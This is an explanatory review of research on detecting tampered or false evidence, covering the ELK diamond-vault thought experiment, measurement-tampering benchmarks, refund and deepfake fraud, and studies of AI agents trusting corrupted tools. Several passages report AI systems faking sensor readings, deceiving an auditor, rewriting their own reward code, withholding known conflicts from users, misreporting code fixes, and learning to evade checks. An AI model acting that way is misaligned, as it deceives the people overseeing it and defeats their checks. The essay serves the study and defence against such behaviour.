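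Physical watermarking has a more basic limit. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán and colleagues show that it catches attackers who eavesdrop on the system but misses those who also work out how the plant responds. These attackers can compute the readings the plant would have produced instead of replaying old recordings, so making the challenge more random doesn't help, as with live face swaps. The group then proposed using several watermarks, and later a design that divides control between local and remote controllers. They proved that, with this later design, the detector catches all three kinds of attacker in their classification.

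### A robot with a replayed camera

A camera is harder to watermark than a thermometer, because nobody can write an equation for how each pixel should respond to a command. Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) used a neural network instead of an equation in *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm.

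One network compresses each camera image to 64 numbers. Another predicts how those numbers will change over the next four steps, given the commands the robot received, including the secret random part. A detector compares the prediction with the images that arrive and updates the probability that an attack is under way. A third network, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the strength of the random part at each moment.

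| | Without random commands | With random commands |
|---|---|---|
| Replays detected after they began | 0 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Normal runs wrongly flagged | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

The detector also flagged the remaining replay, but it had already raised a false alarm before the attack started. The median delay was 1.23 seconds. In a separate test, the robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 attacks when nothing intervened. It never came that close when a persistent alarm switched it to a controlled stop, which relied on the robot's position sensors instead of the camera.

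The detector caught nothing without the random commands, which is good evidence that they made detection possible. But the false alarms are a serious problem. Six in 30 is 20%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 39%. If one run in a thousand were under attack, there would be about 200 false alarms for every real one. The training may be partly responsible, because its reward for the third network includes the same bonus for any probability far from one half, whether the detector is right or wrong.

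The result also covers only simple replays. Parameshwaran and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the live camera images but not the random commands. An attacker with a good enough image generator could watch the arm's small jerks in the live images and copy them into a fake scene. Nobody has tested whether current generators could do this fast enough.

### The diamond in the vault

So far the attacker has been an outsider and the controller has been on the verifier's side, but in AI training the controller may be the party under test. The best-known illustration is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center.

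An AI system runs a vault that holds a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to follow, so they judge the system by what a camera shows. Training rewards plans that end with the diamond visible on the screen. The system can achieve this by stopping a thief, or by letting the thief take the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the lens. Both plans earn the same reward, so nothing in the training favours stopping the thief.

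The system may still contain the missing information. To choose a plan, it has to predict what the plan will do, and a good prediction would include the diamond leaving the vault. The report's question is how to train a system to answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is still there. If people train it on cases where they can check the answer, it could learn to answer according to its own predictions, or according to what a person watching the camera would believe. The two methods give the same answer in every case people can check and differ only when the camera is wrong.

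More cameras are harder to fool, and they may be enough against a weak system. But the report is about systems that could outwit any fixed set of sensors, and such a system would just plan to fake the added camera's image too.

### Rewards from a corrupted channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues analysed a more general version of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In their model, every situation has a true reward, but the agent sees only an observed reward, which may be corrupted. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt could cover its camera. Its observed reward would then be perfect even though the floor was still dirty.

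They proved that learning alone cannot solve this. If true rewards and corruption can follow any pattern, the same observations fit both a world in which the high rewards are real and one in which they are false. In the worst case, every strategy then falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst strategy does.

The problem is hard because an ordinary agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. If its camera is covered, it has to judge that situation through the covered camera. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered agents that can also learn about a situation from other sources, such as a person in the next room who describes the floor or a second camera that films it. If at most *q* sources are corrupt and at least 2*q* + 1 report on the same situation, the uncorrupted ones form a majority. With at most one corrupt source, for example,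 the agent needs three reports. A single source known to be sound would also be enough.

The majority argument allows the sources' errors to be correlated, but it requires a limit on how many sources are corrupt. Assuming such a limit is reasonable when cameras break by accident. It is much less reasonable when a system can tamper with them, because a method that works on one camera may work on all the others. In that case *q* is the number of cameras the system can reach, and adding more cameras of the same kind raises *q* too.

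### Measurements that falsely agree

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, created an experimental version of the vault. They built four text datasets in which several measurements usually show whether something happened, but are sometimes all positive when it didn't.

| Collection | Measurements | How they falsely agree | Did any method beat the simple ones? |
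|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | A program fakes each property separately | Yes, four did |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI in the story deceives the auditor | Yes, but well short of the ceiling |
| Rewritten texts | Whether the text has three features | Other instructions add similar features | Yes, two did |
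| Short programs | Test cases | A wrong program happens to pass them all | No |

In the first collection, the vault is a short computer program. In one example, a robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness. Earlier lines of the program have changed the shine function so that it always returns a diamond's value, and the print function so that it always describes a diamond. The hardness, shine and print readings are therefore all positive, each for a different reason. In one of the stories, an AI with no hope of earning $5 billion in two months plans a fake bank website, a deceptive email to the auditor and a network of invented transactions.

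In the last collection, a wrong result can pass a check without anyone trying to deceive. For example, a program meant to add two numbers doubles the first one instead, but passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

Each collection has a trusted part, simple enough that the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where the detector has no labels showing which measurements are right. Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked inside the models for a sign of whether the diamond was really there. They scored each method by its AUC for telling real successes from fake ones.

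Their most promising method uses the cases in which the measurements disagree. If the shine and hardness readings are positive and the description is not, somebody has probably tampered and failed. The team trained a simple classifier to recognise such cases from the model's internal activity, and applied it to cases in which all the measurements agreed. If successful tampering looks like failed tampering on the inside, the classifier will recognise that too. (Machine learning researchers call such a classifier a probe, but it is not an active probe, since it produces no new evidence about the vault.)

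This method did best on the stories and also helped on the diamonds and the rewritten texts. The paper is inconsistent about the diamond results. According to its results section, no method came close to a classifier trained on the correct answers, but according to its summary, four methods nearly matched it. On the stories, some of the simple methods, trained on the trusted cases, scored below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

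The failure on the short programs is easier to understand. Honest programmers often write code that passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between tests is not a sign of tampering. The models, which had at most 7 billion weights, also predicted the test results poorly.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and people had written or commissioned every act of tampering. Two later projects addressed some of these limitations. Mallen and colleagues, in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and found that simple classifiers could usually still recover the right answer from the models' internal activity. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), rewarded models for gaming their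 instructions in increasingly serious ways. The models then occasionally rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that.

### Why tampering may be easier to detect

Roger and colleagues suggest, for two reasons, that tampering is an easier special case of the problem of getting a system to reveal what it has worked out. They don't claim to solve the general problem.

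The first is that failed attempts leave evidence. If a system hacks one of two cameras and misses the other, the pictures contradict each other. When an honest plan goes wrong, the pictures match, because both show an empty vault. Suppose a system has to fool three cameras and succeeds with each one 90% of the time, independently. About 27% of its attempts will produce conflicting pictures, which gives a detector plenty of examples. That share falls to about 3% if the success rate is 99%, and to zero if one trick fools all three cameras at once. So the evidence becomes scarce as the system becomes more capable, and a detector may have to learn from an earlier version's failed attempts. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could also produce examples of partial tampering themselves.

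The second reason is that the measurements agree in an honest case because the diamond causes all of them, while in a tampered case something else has to reproduce the agreement. If the model that predicts the readings first computes whether the diamond is there and then derives each reading from that, the two cases will differ inside the model even when the readings are identical. The paper presents this as an intuition and includes the caveat that a model might not work this way and might, for example, handle unfamiliar cases by a completely different process.

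Both arguments need several measurements, or one as rich as a video, because a single yes-or-no measurement cannot contradict itself. They also fail when someone other than the AI is trying to tamper. If the AI protects the cameras from a burglar's attack, the result can look much like a successful attack, because in both cases the cameras could easily have ended up disagreeing.

The method is limited to concrete results that people could measure soon after the event. Roger and colleagues give the example of a power plant, where an AI might buy electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters. Perfect tampering detection would solve that problem, but it would not help with research whose value nobody can judge until much later, because there is no measurement to protect.

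### Predicting the probe and reaching the channel

Someone could test the vault's cameras by removing the diamond on a random, unannounced day and checking whether the cameras show that it is gone. A picture stuck in front of the lens would fail this test at once. But a system that controls the cameras and notices the removal could take the picture down until the test was over. As in PyCRA, the result depends on whether the attacker can react in time, and software can react much faster than a person can carry off a diamond.

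Surprise is useful only against a party that cannot recognise the probe and adjust its reply in time. Physical watermarking also requires that the party under test not know the random numbers added to the control commands. If an AI system is the controller, it cannot be trusted to add them itself. A separate component must add them after the system issues its command, and the system must not be able to read that component's memory.

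A channel that the party under test cannot influence is more useful, because it works even when the check is expected. Even if the system knows that a guard will open the vault and look every Monday, it still has to keep the diamond there on Mondays. The only reason to make the visits random is to ensure that the diamond is there on the other days too.

Training can undo both protections. If developers penalise the tampering that a check detects, they discourage tampering but also favour any form of it that the check misses. After enough rounds, the system may in effect have learned to predict the check without ever being shown how it works. Roger and colleagues tested their detectors only on fixed collections of text, so their scores don't measure how well the detectors would work against a system learning to evade them. Developers can keep some measurements out of training and use them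 only to see whether the others are still accurate. But each time they change the training in response to those measurements, the measurements become a little less independent of it.

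## What merchants, companies and fact-checkers do in practice

The buyers and fraudsters people face in everyday work are less formidable than a system trained against its own checks. But the people checking claims have deadlines to meet and customers to keep, which often determine whether they probe at all.

### Refund disputes in Chinese e-commerce

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 people who handle refund disputes on Chinese shopping platforms such as Taobao and Pinduoduo. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for platforms, with one person in both groups. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

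Most checks start with the photo. One merchant doubted a picture of a plastic phone case that had snapped neatly across the middle, because plastic seemed unlikely to break that way. Others enlarge the photo in Photoshop, read its metadata or ask a colleague. They have little trust in detection software. One merchant's tool mainly looks for watermarks, so it finds nothing once a buyer removes them.

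Some checks already go beyond the submitted photo. A reverse image search can show that a picture was online before the buyer submitted it. Merchants also compare suspicious pictures in group chats, and one reported that a single manipulated photo had supported claims against four shops at once. Neither method helps much with a picture that a buyer has just generated and used only once.

If a photo still looks wrong, staff may ask for other angles or a video, because a second view is harder to fake consistently. One platform worker said buyers who are asked for more pictures and videos "usually cannot fabricate it". The extra material can also help the merchant claim compensation from the courier, so the request may be useful even when the buyer is honest.

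Merchants can also offer a replacement, or a refund on return of the goods. Merchants say cheats tend to refuse both offers because they want to keep the item and get cash. A return also lets the shop inspect the item, which should be much better than a second photo. But platforms often refund the buyer before the parcel arrives. Some buyers then send back a counterfeit, or ask the carrier to reroute the parcel to them and keep both the item and the money. Once the platform has closed the case, merchants find it very hard to recover the payment, whatever the inspection shows.

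### Why merchants often don't probe

One merchant said customers mostly decline to make real-time unboxing videos. Another pointed out that nobody can force a buyer to take photos after receiving a parcel. A buyer who has already opened the parcel cannot film the first opening.

Claims about perishable goods are even harder to check. A furniture seller can film an item before dispatch and compare it with the buyer's pictures. The Jiaxing fruit seller's films show what left the shop, but the fruit could still have gone mouldy in the van. A fresh photo taken two days after delivery is also inconclusive, because any mould may have grown in the buyer's kitchen.

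Platforms also reward speed. One merchant said shops sometimes have to reply within minutes or lose points on their service score. A platform worker described losing a performance bonus if the response rate was too low, and another said catching a fraud earned no reward. Some refunds are approved automatically based on two pictures.

A platform may not check claims for small sums at all. One worker said their platform approves most refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan, about $3, and treats the cost as an internal loss. This fits the theory of costly verification, because a few minutes of staff time can cost more than the goods. A fruit merchant in the study earned about one yuan per order. Platforms look more closely at accounts that ask for refunds unusually often, to stop people exploiting the limit, though a cheat with several accounts and devices can be hard to trace.

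Of the 17 merchants, 12 said that gathering evidence was a far greater burden for them than making a claim was for the buyer. Some also pay claims they believe are false, because a bad review would cost them more than the refund. Even a perfect probe would have little value for these merchants, since they would pay the claim regardless of the result.

### What the interviews cannot establish

The interviews show which probes people use and why, but not how often those probes give the right answer, because merchants rarely learn the truth about a disputed parcel. They won't report a fake that fooled them as fraud, and they may mistake an honest buyer who gives up for a cheat they caught. Zhang and colleagues interviewed no fraudsters and made no measurements of their own, and they warn that their sample cannot show how common this kind of fraud is.

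The missing numbers matter most for refusals, because a refusal is only weak evidence of fraud if honest buyers often refuse too. The interviews suggest that refusals are common but don't give separate rates for honest and dishonest buyers.

A platform could estimate both error rates by hiring testers to file claims it knows to be true or false. The testers would probably be more patient than real customers, so the test would underestimate how often customers refuse a request for video, but it would at least show how many fakes survive one.

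### The Hong Kong video call

Much larger payments can also go through without a check. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a London-based design firm, sent fraudsters HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported the 15 transfers in February, before Arup was publicly named.

The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, describes how the fraud worked. The employee received an email that appeared to come from the chief financial officer (CFO) at the British head office, with an invitation to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police believe the fraudsters had made the conference in advance from public videos and recordings of the CFO's voice. They gave an instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. According to Fortune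 (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside.

Police say the meeting was a recording and that the employee and the fraudsters never interacted during it, though people often cite the case as an example of live deepfakes and Xavier describes it as a live business meeting. If the police are right, the fraud doesn't show that deepfakes can pass a live challenge, because nobody set one. An unexpected question would probably have exposed the recording.

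In a *call-back*, the employee would have ended the meeting, looked up the CFO's number in the company directory and called to ask whether the CFO had ordered the transfers. Unlike a gesture challenge, which checks only who is on the screen, a call-back checks the instruction itself, so it works even if the face and voice in the meeting are flawless.

Calling the CFO on a number from the directory won't expose the fraud if the fraudsters have diverted the CFO's phone, or if the real CFO is dishonest or has fallen for another fake. The fraudsters can also simply describe the transactions as confidential, which discourages the employee from asking anyone.

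Dezeen reports that the fraud came to light when the employee eventually raised the matter with headquarters, an independent source. The transfers averaged about HK$13 million each, so raising it after the first one or two would probably have saved most of the money.

Cost is a poor reason to skip this check before a large payment. If a call takes $10 of staff time and always stops the fraud, it is worth making before a $25 million payment even if only one such request in 2.5 million is false. For a 20-yuan refund, the same call would cost more than the refund.

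### Advice on call-backs and evidence that they work

The Hong Kong Government's reply also lists police advice to the public. People should phone to verify any request for money that seems to come from a friend or relative in a video or audio recording. They can also ask a video caller to turn their head, test the caller with questions about the conversation, or ring an anti-scam helpline. The advice on phoning doesn't cover requests from an employer or where to find the number. Xavier's version for companies is stricter, because it requires a number registered in advance.

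The main argument for call-backs is that two channels are hard to corrupt at once. The Arup fraud supports this, since contact with headquarters exposed the deception, but one case is too few to estimate a success rate. Police statistics add little. The Hong Kong Government counted only three fraud cases involving AI deepfakes between January and November 2024, and an employee who stops a fraud with a phone call may never report it.

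A company could get better evidence by sending its own staff staged payment requests and recording how many people called back, where they found the number and how many paid anyway. It could then distinguish call-backs that gave the wrong answer from cases where the employee never called. Arup's loss was of the second kind, since no one called back before the money had gone.

### How fact-checkers judge a website

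It would therefore help if people habitually looked for outside evidence. The closest well-studied example is *lateral reading*, which means leaving an unfamiliar web page to find out what other sources say about it or the organisation behind it. Vertical reading means staying on the page and judging it by its design, references and tone. This kind of reading is a form of artifact forensics, though the reader is usually looking for signs of bias or incompetence rather than forgery.

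Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In the first task, participants compared articles about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, and the American College of Pediatricians, which has a few hundred and split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. In the second, they evaluated a minimum-wage website that a public relations firm for restaurants and hotels had set up through a research institute. In the third, they had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit.

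| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for judging the College's site (0 to 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| Time before leaving its first page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Score for the minimum-wage site (0 to 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Share who found the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Score for the lawsuit's funding (0 to 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
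| Time to find the funder | 128 s | 121 s | 102 s |

Every fact-checker considered the Academy more reliable, while 60% of the students chose the College. Seven of the ten historians commented on the references at the end of the College's article, which the College had chosen itself, and several said that these made them trust it more. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the site before searching for the organisation's name, and knew its background within a minute and a half.

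Lateral reading wasn't always faster. In the lawsuit task, the students found the funder before the fact-checkers did, but often through a partisan site that they didn't check. The fact-checkers spent longer reading the search results before they clicked on anything, and they confirmed the funder's name with a second source.

Many students left the page but only clicked around other parts of the minimum-wage site, where the same organisation controlled everything they read. One historian ran a search, but phrased it so that the results all came from the site under investigation, then gave up and went back to the original page.

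The comparison has limits. The groups differed in age and training as well as in reading habits, and the fact-checkers already knew a lot about which news organisations and campaign groups to trust. Two of the ten historians worked much like the fact-checkers. Wineburg and McGrew chose the sites, two of which concealed or played down their backers' interests, and say other sites might have given different results. To find out whether the habit itself helps, researchers have to teach it to some people and compare them with people who weren't taught it.

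### Trials of teaching it

*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 first-year college students who took lessons in lateral reading with 94 who took the usual civics course. The same four instructors taught both groups. The lessons filled six class sessions and came with three homework assignments. Before and after the course, students judged four pieces of online content, such as a photograph of supposedly mutated flowers near the Fukushima nuclear plant, and explained their reasoning. They received the top score of 4 on a problem only if they had searched elsewhere and reached the right conclusion.

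Afterwards, the students who had taken the lessons earned that top score on an average of 1.07 of the four problems, compared with 0.03 for the others. Their odds of getting a higher score on a problem were 5.66 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.34 to 13.68), after adjustment for homework and other differences. Each homework assignment attempted was associated with odds a further 1.62 times as high, though more motivated students may have done more homework.

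The lessons had a large effect, but even trained students combined a search with the right answer on only about a quarter of the problems. The scores may also exaggerate the change in behaviour, because graders relied on what students wrote, and someone who has just learned about lateral reading is more likely to mention a search. The final test came about two weeks after the last class practice, and Brodsky and colleagues say more research is needed to show whether the gains last.

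Before the lessons, students correctly answered 74% of general questions about how the media work, but only 7% of the students read laterally and reached the right conclusion on at least one of the four problems.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, reports a larger trial in the high schools of one American city. According to Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, about 500 students took part, and half of them had six 50-minute lessons. Those students doubled their scores but still earned only half the available points. The gain does not measure lateral reading alone, because some test tasks covered other skills, such as recognising sponsored content.

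Results for adults have been weaker. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions*, a randomised trial published in 2026, tested two short interventions on 2,666 adults in Germany. One taught people to investigate a news outlet, and the other to search for evidence about a particular claim. After either one, people were slightly better at telling good information from bad, but some of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Two weeks later, scores had improved in all groups, perhaps because participants had practised with the test.

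The longest of these follow-ups is Nygren and Efimova's (2025) *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, a study of 459 Swedish students, some of whom had taken a single-lesson fact-checking workshop. Three months later, those students were not significantly better than the others at judging news and did not report using verification tools more often. Earlier research on the same workshop found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations soon after the lesson. The habit may have faded, but a small lasting benefit cannot be ruled out. The trial ended up with fewer than half of the 1,000 students planned, and the researchers could not fully control how the school assigned classes to the workshop.

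Searching can also make people's judgements worse. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* reports that people can find misinformation more believable after searching online to evaluate it. Its first experiment compared 872 people whom researchers encouraged to search before judging false or misleading articles with 876 who judged the same articles without that encouragement. Nygren and Efimova suggest that searching can backfire because people who know little about a subject may end up with evidence from poor sources. Several sites repeating one false story can then look like independent confirmation.

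### What carries over to AI agents

The human trials suggest that an agent's behaviour should be tested separately from its knowledge. A language model may correctly explain why it should consult an outside source and still judge a refund claim from the photo alone. This gap is easier to study in agents than in students, because an agent's log contains every tool call, while Brodsky and colleagues had to infer students' searches from their written answers.

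The experimenter still has to interpret a log of searches, because an agent can make the same mistake as the historian whose results all came from the site she was investigating. The experimenter has to record who controls each source and where its information came from. Otherwise, an agent that opens ten pages on the claimant's website will seem more careful than one that queries the carrier once.

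Incentives probably matter for agents too. The platform worker with a response-rate bonus had a reason to close cases quickly, and an agent will learn to do the same if its training rewards speed over correct verdicts. Agents may also be vulnerable to the kind of pressure used on the Arup employee. Developers train them to follow instructions, which is a problem when an agent needs to check the identity of the person giving the instructions.

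However, the effect sizes are a poor guide to how well training would work on an agent, because the students had a few hours of teaching, while an agent can practise on thousands of cases and receive a score for each. An agent's weights don't change during three months without practice, but later training on other tasks can change them, and new tools or instructions can change its behaviour. A test of whether an agent's training has lasted should therefore come after such changes instead of after a fixed delay.

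## What AI agents do when evidence is false but could be checked

When a tool gives an agent false information, the agent can go wrong in three ways. It may not notice that the information conflicts with something else it knows or can see. It may notice the conflict but not check. Or it may check and then fail to act on what it finds. These failures need different remedies. An agent that never checks may improve if it is told to check or rewarded for checking, but more checking won't help an agent that ignores the results.

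*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an office agent that missed a conflict between what it assumed and what its screen showed. The agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to switch from the first colleague's chat to the second's, but the switch failed and the first chat stayed open. The agent carried on as if the switch had worked and sent the first colleague the second colleague's password. Nobody had tried to deceive it, and the evidence that the switch had failed was already on the screen.

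### Tools that return false answers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 language models with three tools that returned false information.

- **Web search.** The models answered 418 factual questions and could search as often as they liked. An editing program rewrote the relevant search results so that they all supported one false answer. In the plausible version this was a real value that is easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. In a cruder version it was the answer to an unrelated question, so that the results named "11" as the chancellor.
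- **Sub-agent.** A sub-agent is a second AI model to which an agent hands part of its work. Here it summarised research papers and novels, and the agent passed the summaries on to the user. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one, or added a false claim and left the rest alone.
- **Code executor.** This tool runs a program and returns the output. The models used it for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers' software multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. A second version used factors of up to 101.

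The *adoption rate* is how often a model repeated the false content in its final answer after the tool had returned it.

| Average over 14 models | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the tool | 54.7% | 28.8% | 85.3% |
| Adopted plausible false content | 68.0% | 40.1% | 35.5% |
| Adopted it on items the model got right without the tool | 56.4% | 26.8% | 33.5% |
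| Adopted unrelated answers, added claims or larger errors | 12.6% | 27.3% | 24.5% |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With web search, adoption of plausible false answers ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83% for GPT-5.4 nano. With the code executor, it ranged from 5% for Muse Glimmer to 60% for GPT-5.4 nano. Many of the 14 models are small, so Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four other models: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. These adopted the false answer 49% to 59% of the time. The test did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

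Errors also add up when an agent uses several tools. On 54 tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it, six models averaged more than 98% accuracy when the tools returned correct values. Average accuracy fell to 26% with the sub-agent and 20% with web search when both tools returned false values.

### When believing the tool is a mistake

Adopting a tool's false answer can be reasonable, because tools exist to supply what a model doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore also report an *override rate* (third row of the table), the adoption rate on items that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

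Even an override can come from a sensible policy of trusting search results. For six of the models, accuracy was 94% with correct search results and 53% from memory. An agent that always believed its search results would do better than one that never searched, unless more than about 44% of the results were false. Trust makes particular sense for facts that change quickly, because a model's memory of them may be out of date. Adoption was higher for those facts (77%) than for facts that never change (60%), but the override rate for facts that never change was still 54%.

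The arithmetic results are harder to excuse, because a correct answer doesn't go out of date. GPT-5.4 nano solved 94% of the problems by itself, yet it adopted the false number in 60% of the cases where it could find the right one. The models did apply a rough plausibility test, adopting 56% of false numbers with the right sign but only 15% of those with the wrong sign.

Six models adopted the same false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code executor and 1.8% of the time when the user stated it in a message. However, the code executor version also instructed the models to use the tool to solve the problem, so some of their apparent trust in the tool may have been obedience to that instruction.

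The highest adoption rate, 94.7%, came from a separate test in which models answered questions about long documents that only the sub-agent had read. The override rate was 91.9%, but some of the correct answers that the sub-agent displaced were probably lucky guesses. The questions had four options, so a model guessing at random would be right in at least two of three attempts about 16% of the time.

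### Noticing the conflict and repeating the error

Models often detected that something was wrong. Nearly all of them called the code executor more often when it returned false numbers. Yang and colleagues also examined the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B reported the false number in 355 of the arithmetic runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of those runs and gave the correct value in 73%, but the model never warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B had 173 such runs. It mentioned a conflict in 96% of them and warned the user in 12.

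A model that works out the right value but reports the wrong one has checked and then not acted on the result. Reasoning helped overall, since both Qwen models adopted fewer plausible false answers with reasoning than without it. The percentages above cover only the runs in which reasoning did not help.

Across web search and the code executor, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning to the user about it. Muse Glimmer gave most of those warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%. The models were instructed to give a short final answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged caveats, although they could write one above the answer.

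It is less clear how often other models noticed a conflict. The GPT models mentioned one in only 4% to 15% of the available reasoning, but their provider releases summaries of the reasoning, which can omit doubts. The count also includes remarks about rounding or formatting, which a model can make without suspecting that the answer is false.

Calling the tool again was a poor check because the second call went through the same corrupted tool. A new search returned the same false answer, and the sub-agent repeated the same summary. A simple test would have exposed the corrupted code executor, however. It multiplied every number in a problem by the same factor, so an agent that told it to print 1 would have seen something like 1.37. The agent could then have divided its results by that factor to recover the right answer.

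In three models, a simple classifier could use internal activity to tell accepted false numbers from accepted correct ones, with an AUC of at least 0.993. Yang and colleagues then tried pushing the models' activity in the direction associated with false returns. On 100 new problems, a weak push cut how often Qwen3-30B adopted false numbers from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. A push four times as strong ruined its answers even when the code executor was working properly, and the other two models gained little or no accuracy.

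### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tried three additional instructions on six models. The "Compare" instruction was to compare the tool's answer with the model's existing knowledge. "Verify" was to respond to a conflict with a substantially different check that looked for independent evidence against the answer. "Disclose" was to report conflicting evidence to the user.

| Adoption of plausible false content | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
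|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Yang and colleagues recommend "Verify" because it left accuracy almost unchanged when the tools were correct, while "Compare" lowered it by 3.3 points for web search and 4.4 for the sub-agent. Nearly all of the web search loss came from Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy dropped from 91% to 72%. A developer using another model might reasonably prefer "Compare".

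The test probably understates what "Verify" could do, because no second search could reach an honest source. With the code executor, the instruction also allowed the model to derive the answer another way. This independent check may explain why adoption fell by 10 points with the code executor and by only about 4 with the other tools. The effect also varied between models. "Verify" halved GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of false arithmetic but did not reduce its adoption of false search results.

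Labels on the search results had a small effect. When every result was labeled "low reliability" and the models were instructed to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With "high reliability" it was 74.9%. Labels naming a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Without the instruction, no label had a statistically significant average effect. Since all the results for a question had the same label, a model could not choose a result with a better label and had to rely on its memory or say it was unsure.

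Training did not help much either. The team tried four recipes on three models, using web search:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates successful examples. One version used only examples with correct search results, and another added 64 examples of a model resisting false ones.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) shows the model pairs of replies to the same false result and trains it to prefer the reply that resists.
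- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, rewards correct answers whether the search results are true or false.

Only DPO lowered adoption in all three models. Its largest reduction was 4.7 points, from 83.1% to 78.4% for Qwen3-30B, and accuracy with correct results fell by 1.7 points. Fine-tuning on correct results lowered adoption by 6.1 points in Gemma-4-31B, but it also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. In GPT-OSS-20B, it raised adoption by 12 points. GRPO preserved accuracy but slightly increased adoption in two of the three models.

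These results don't rule out training as a solution, because the recipes used only a few hundred examples or questions each. DPO and GRPO training also began after the false result had arrived, so the models practised judging that result instead of looking for another source.

### Claims passed between agents

Agents increasingly receive information from other agents, including reports of finished work. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked such reports on AITRAP, an online platform for AI agents where a coordinating account announces fixes. Among 179 announcements, they found ten claims of specific code changes. They looked for each change in the code and found six in the file the announcement named, and eight somewhere in the folders they searched.

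Ten claims from one platform are far too few to estimate how often agents misreport their work. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share confirmed in the named file would run from 26% to 88%. The human author also operates the account that made the announcements, so it's unclear how many of the errors came from an AI system.

The four failures look more like wrong file locations than invented fixes. Two changes were in a different file, and one was in a folder outside the search. Lei and Lei call the fourth failure "not reproducible" because they later found the code in a file with the right name. They also tested whether each file had changed since its announcement, and three files had not. But this is a poor test, because a file fixed before its announcement would also fail.

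The study is more useful as an example of how quick a check can be. A text search of the code takes seconds and doesn't rely on the announcement, though it shows only that a change exists, not that it works. An agent will run such a check only if it knows that nobody has done so yet, and that information is easily lost.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studied how AI systems lose track of whether a claim has been verified. In many systems, one agent proposes an action, other models summarise and store the proposal, and a monitor model approves or refuses it as a safety check. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor access to company data. The monitor then read one of two notes. One was labelled "unverified" and attributed the claim of authorisation to the planning agent. The other presented the authorisation as fact.

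Removing the label and the attribution raised approval from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. The label had no effect on some monitors, such as Mistral-7B, which approved every request in both versions.

Ordinary processing often removed the warning label. In 60 summaries, the models dropped it and stated the authorisation as fact 10% to 13% of the time. Models that compressed notes for storage did the same in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. When Hu ran requests through a full chain of summariser, memory and monitor, the approval rate for risky requests rose from at most 5% to between 57% and 81%.

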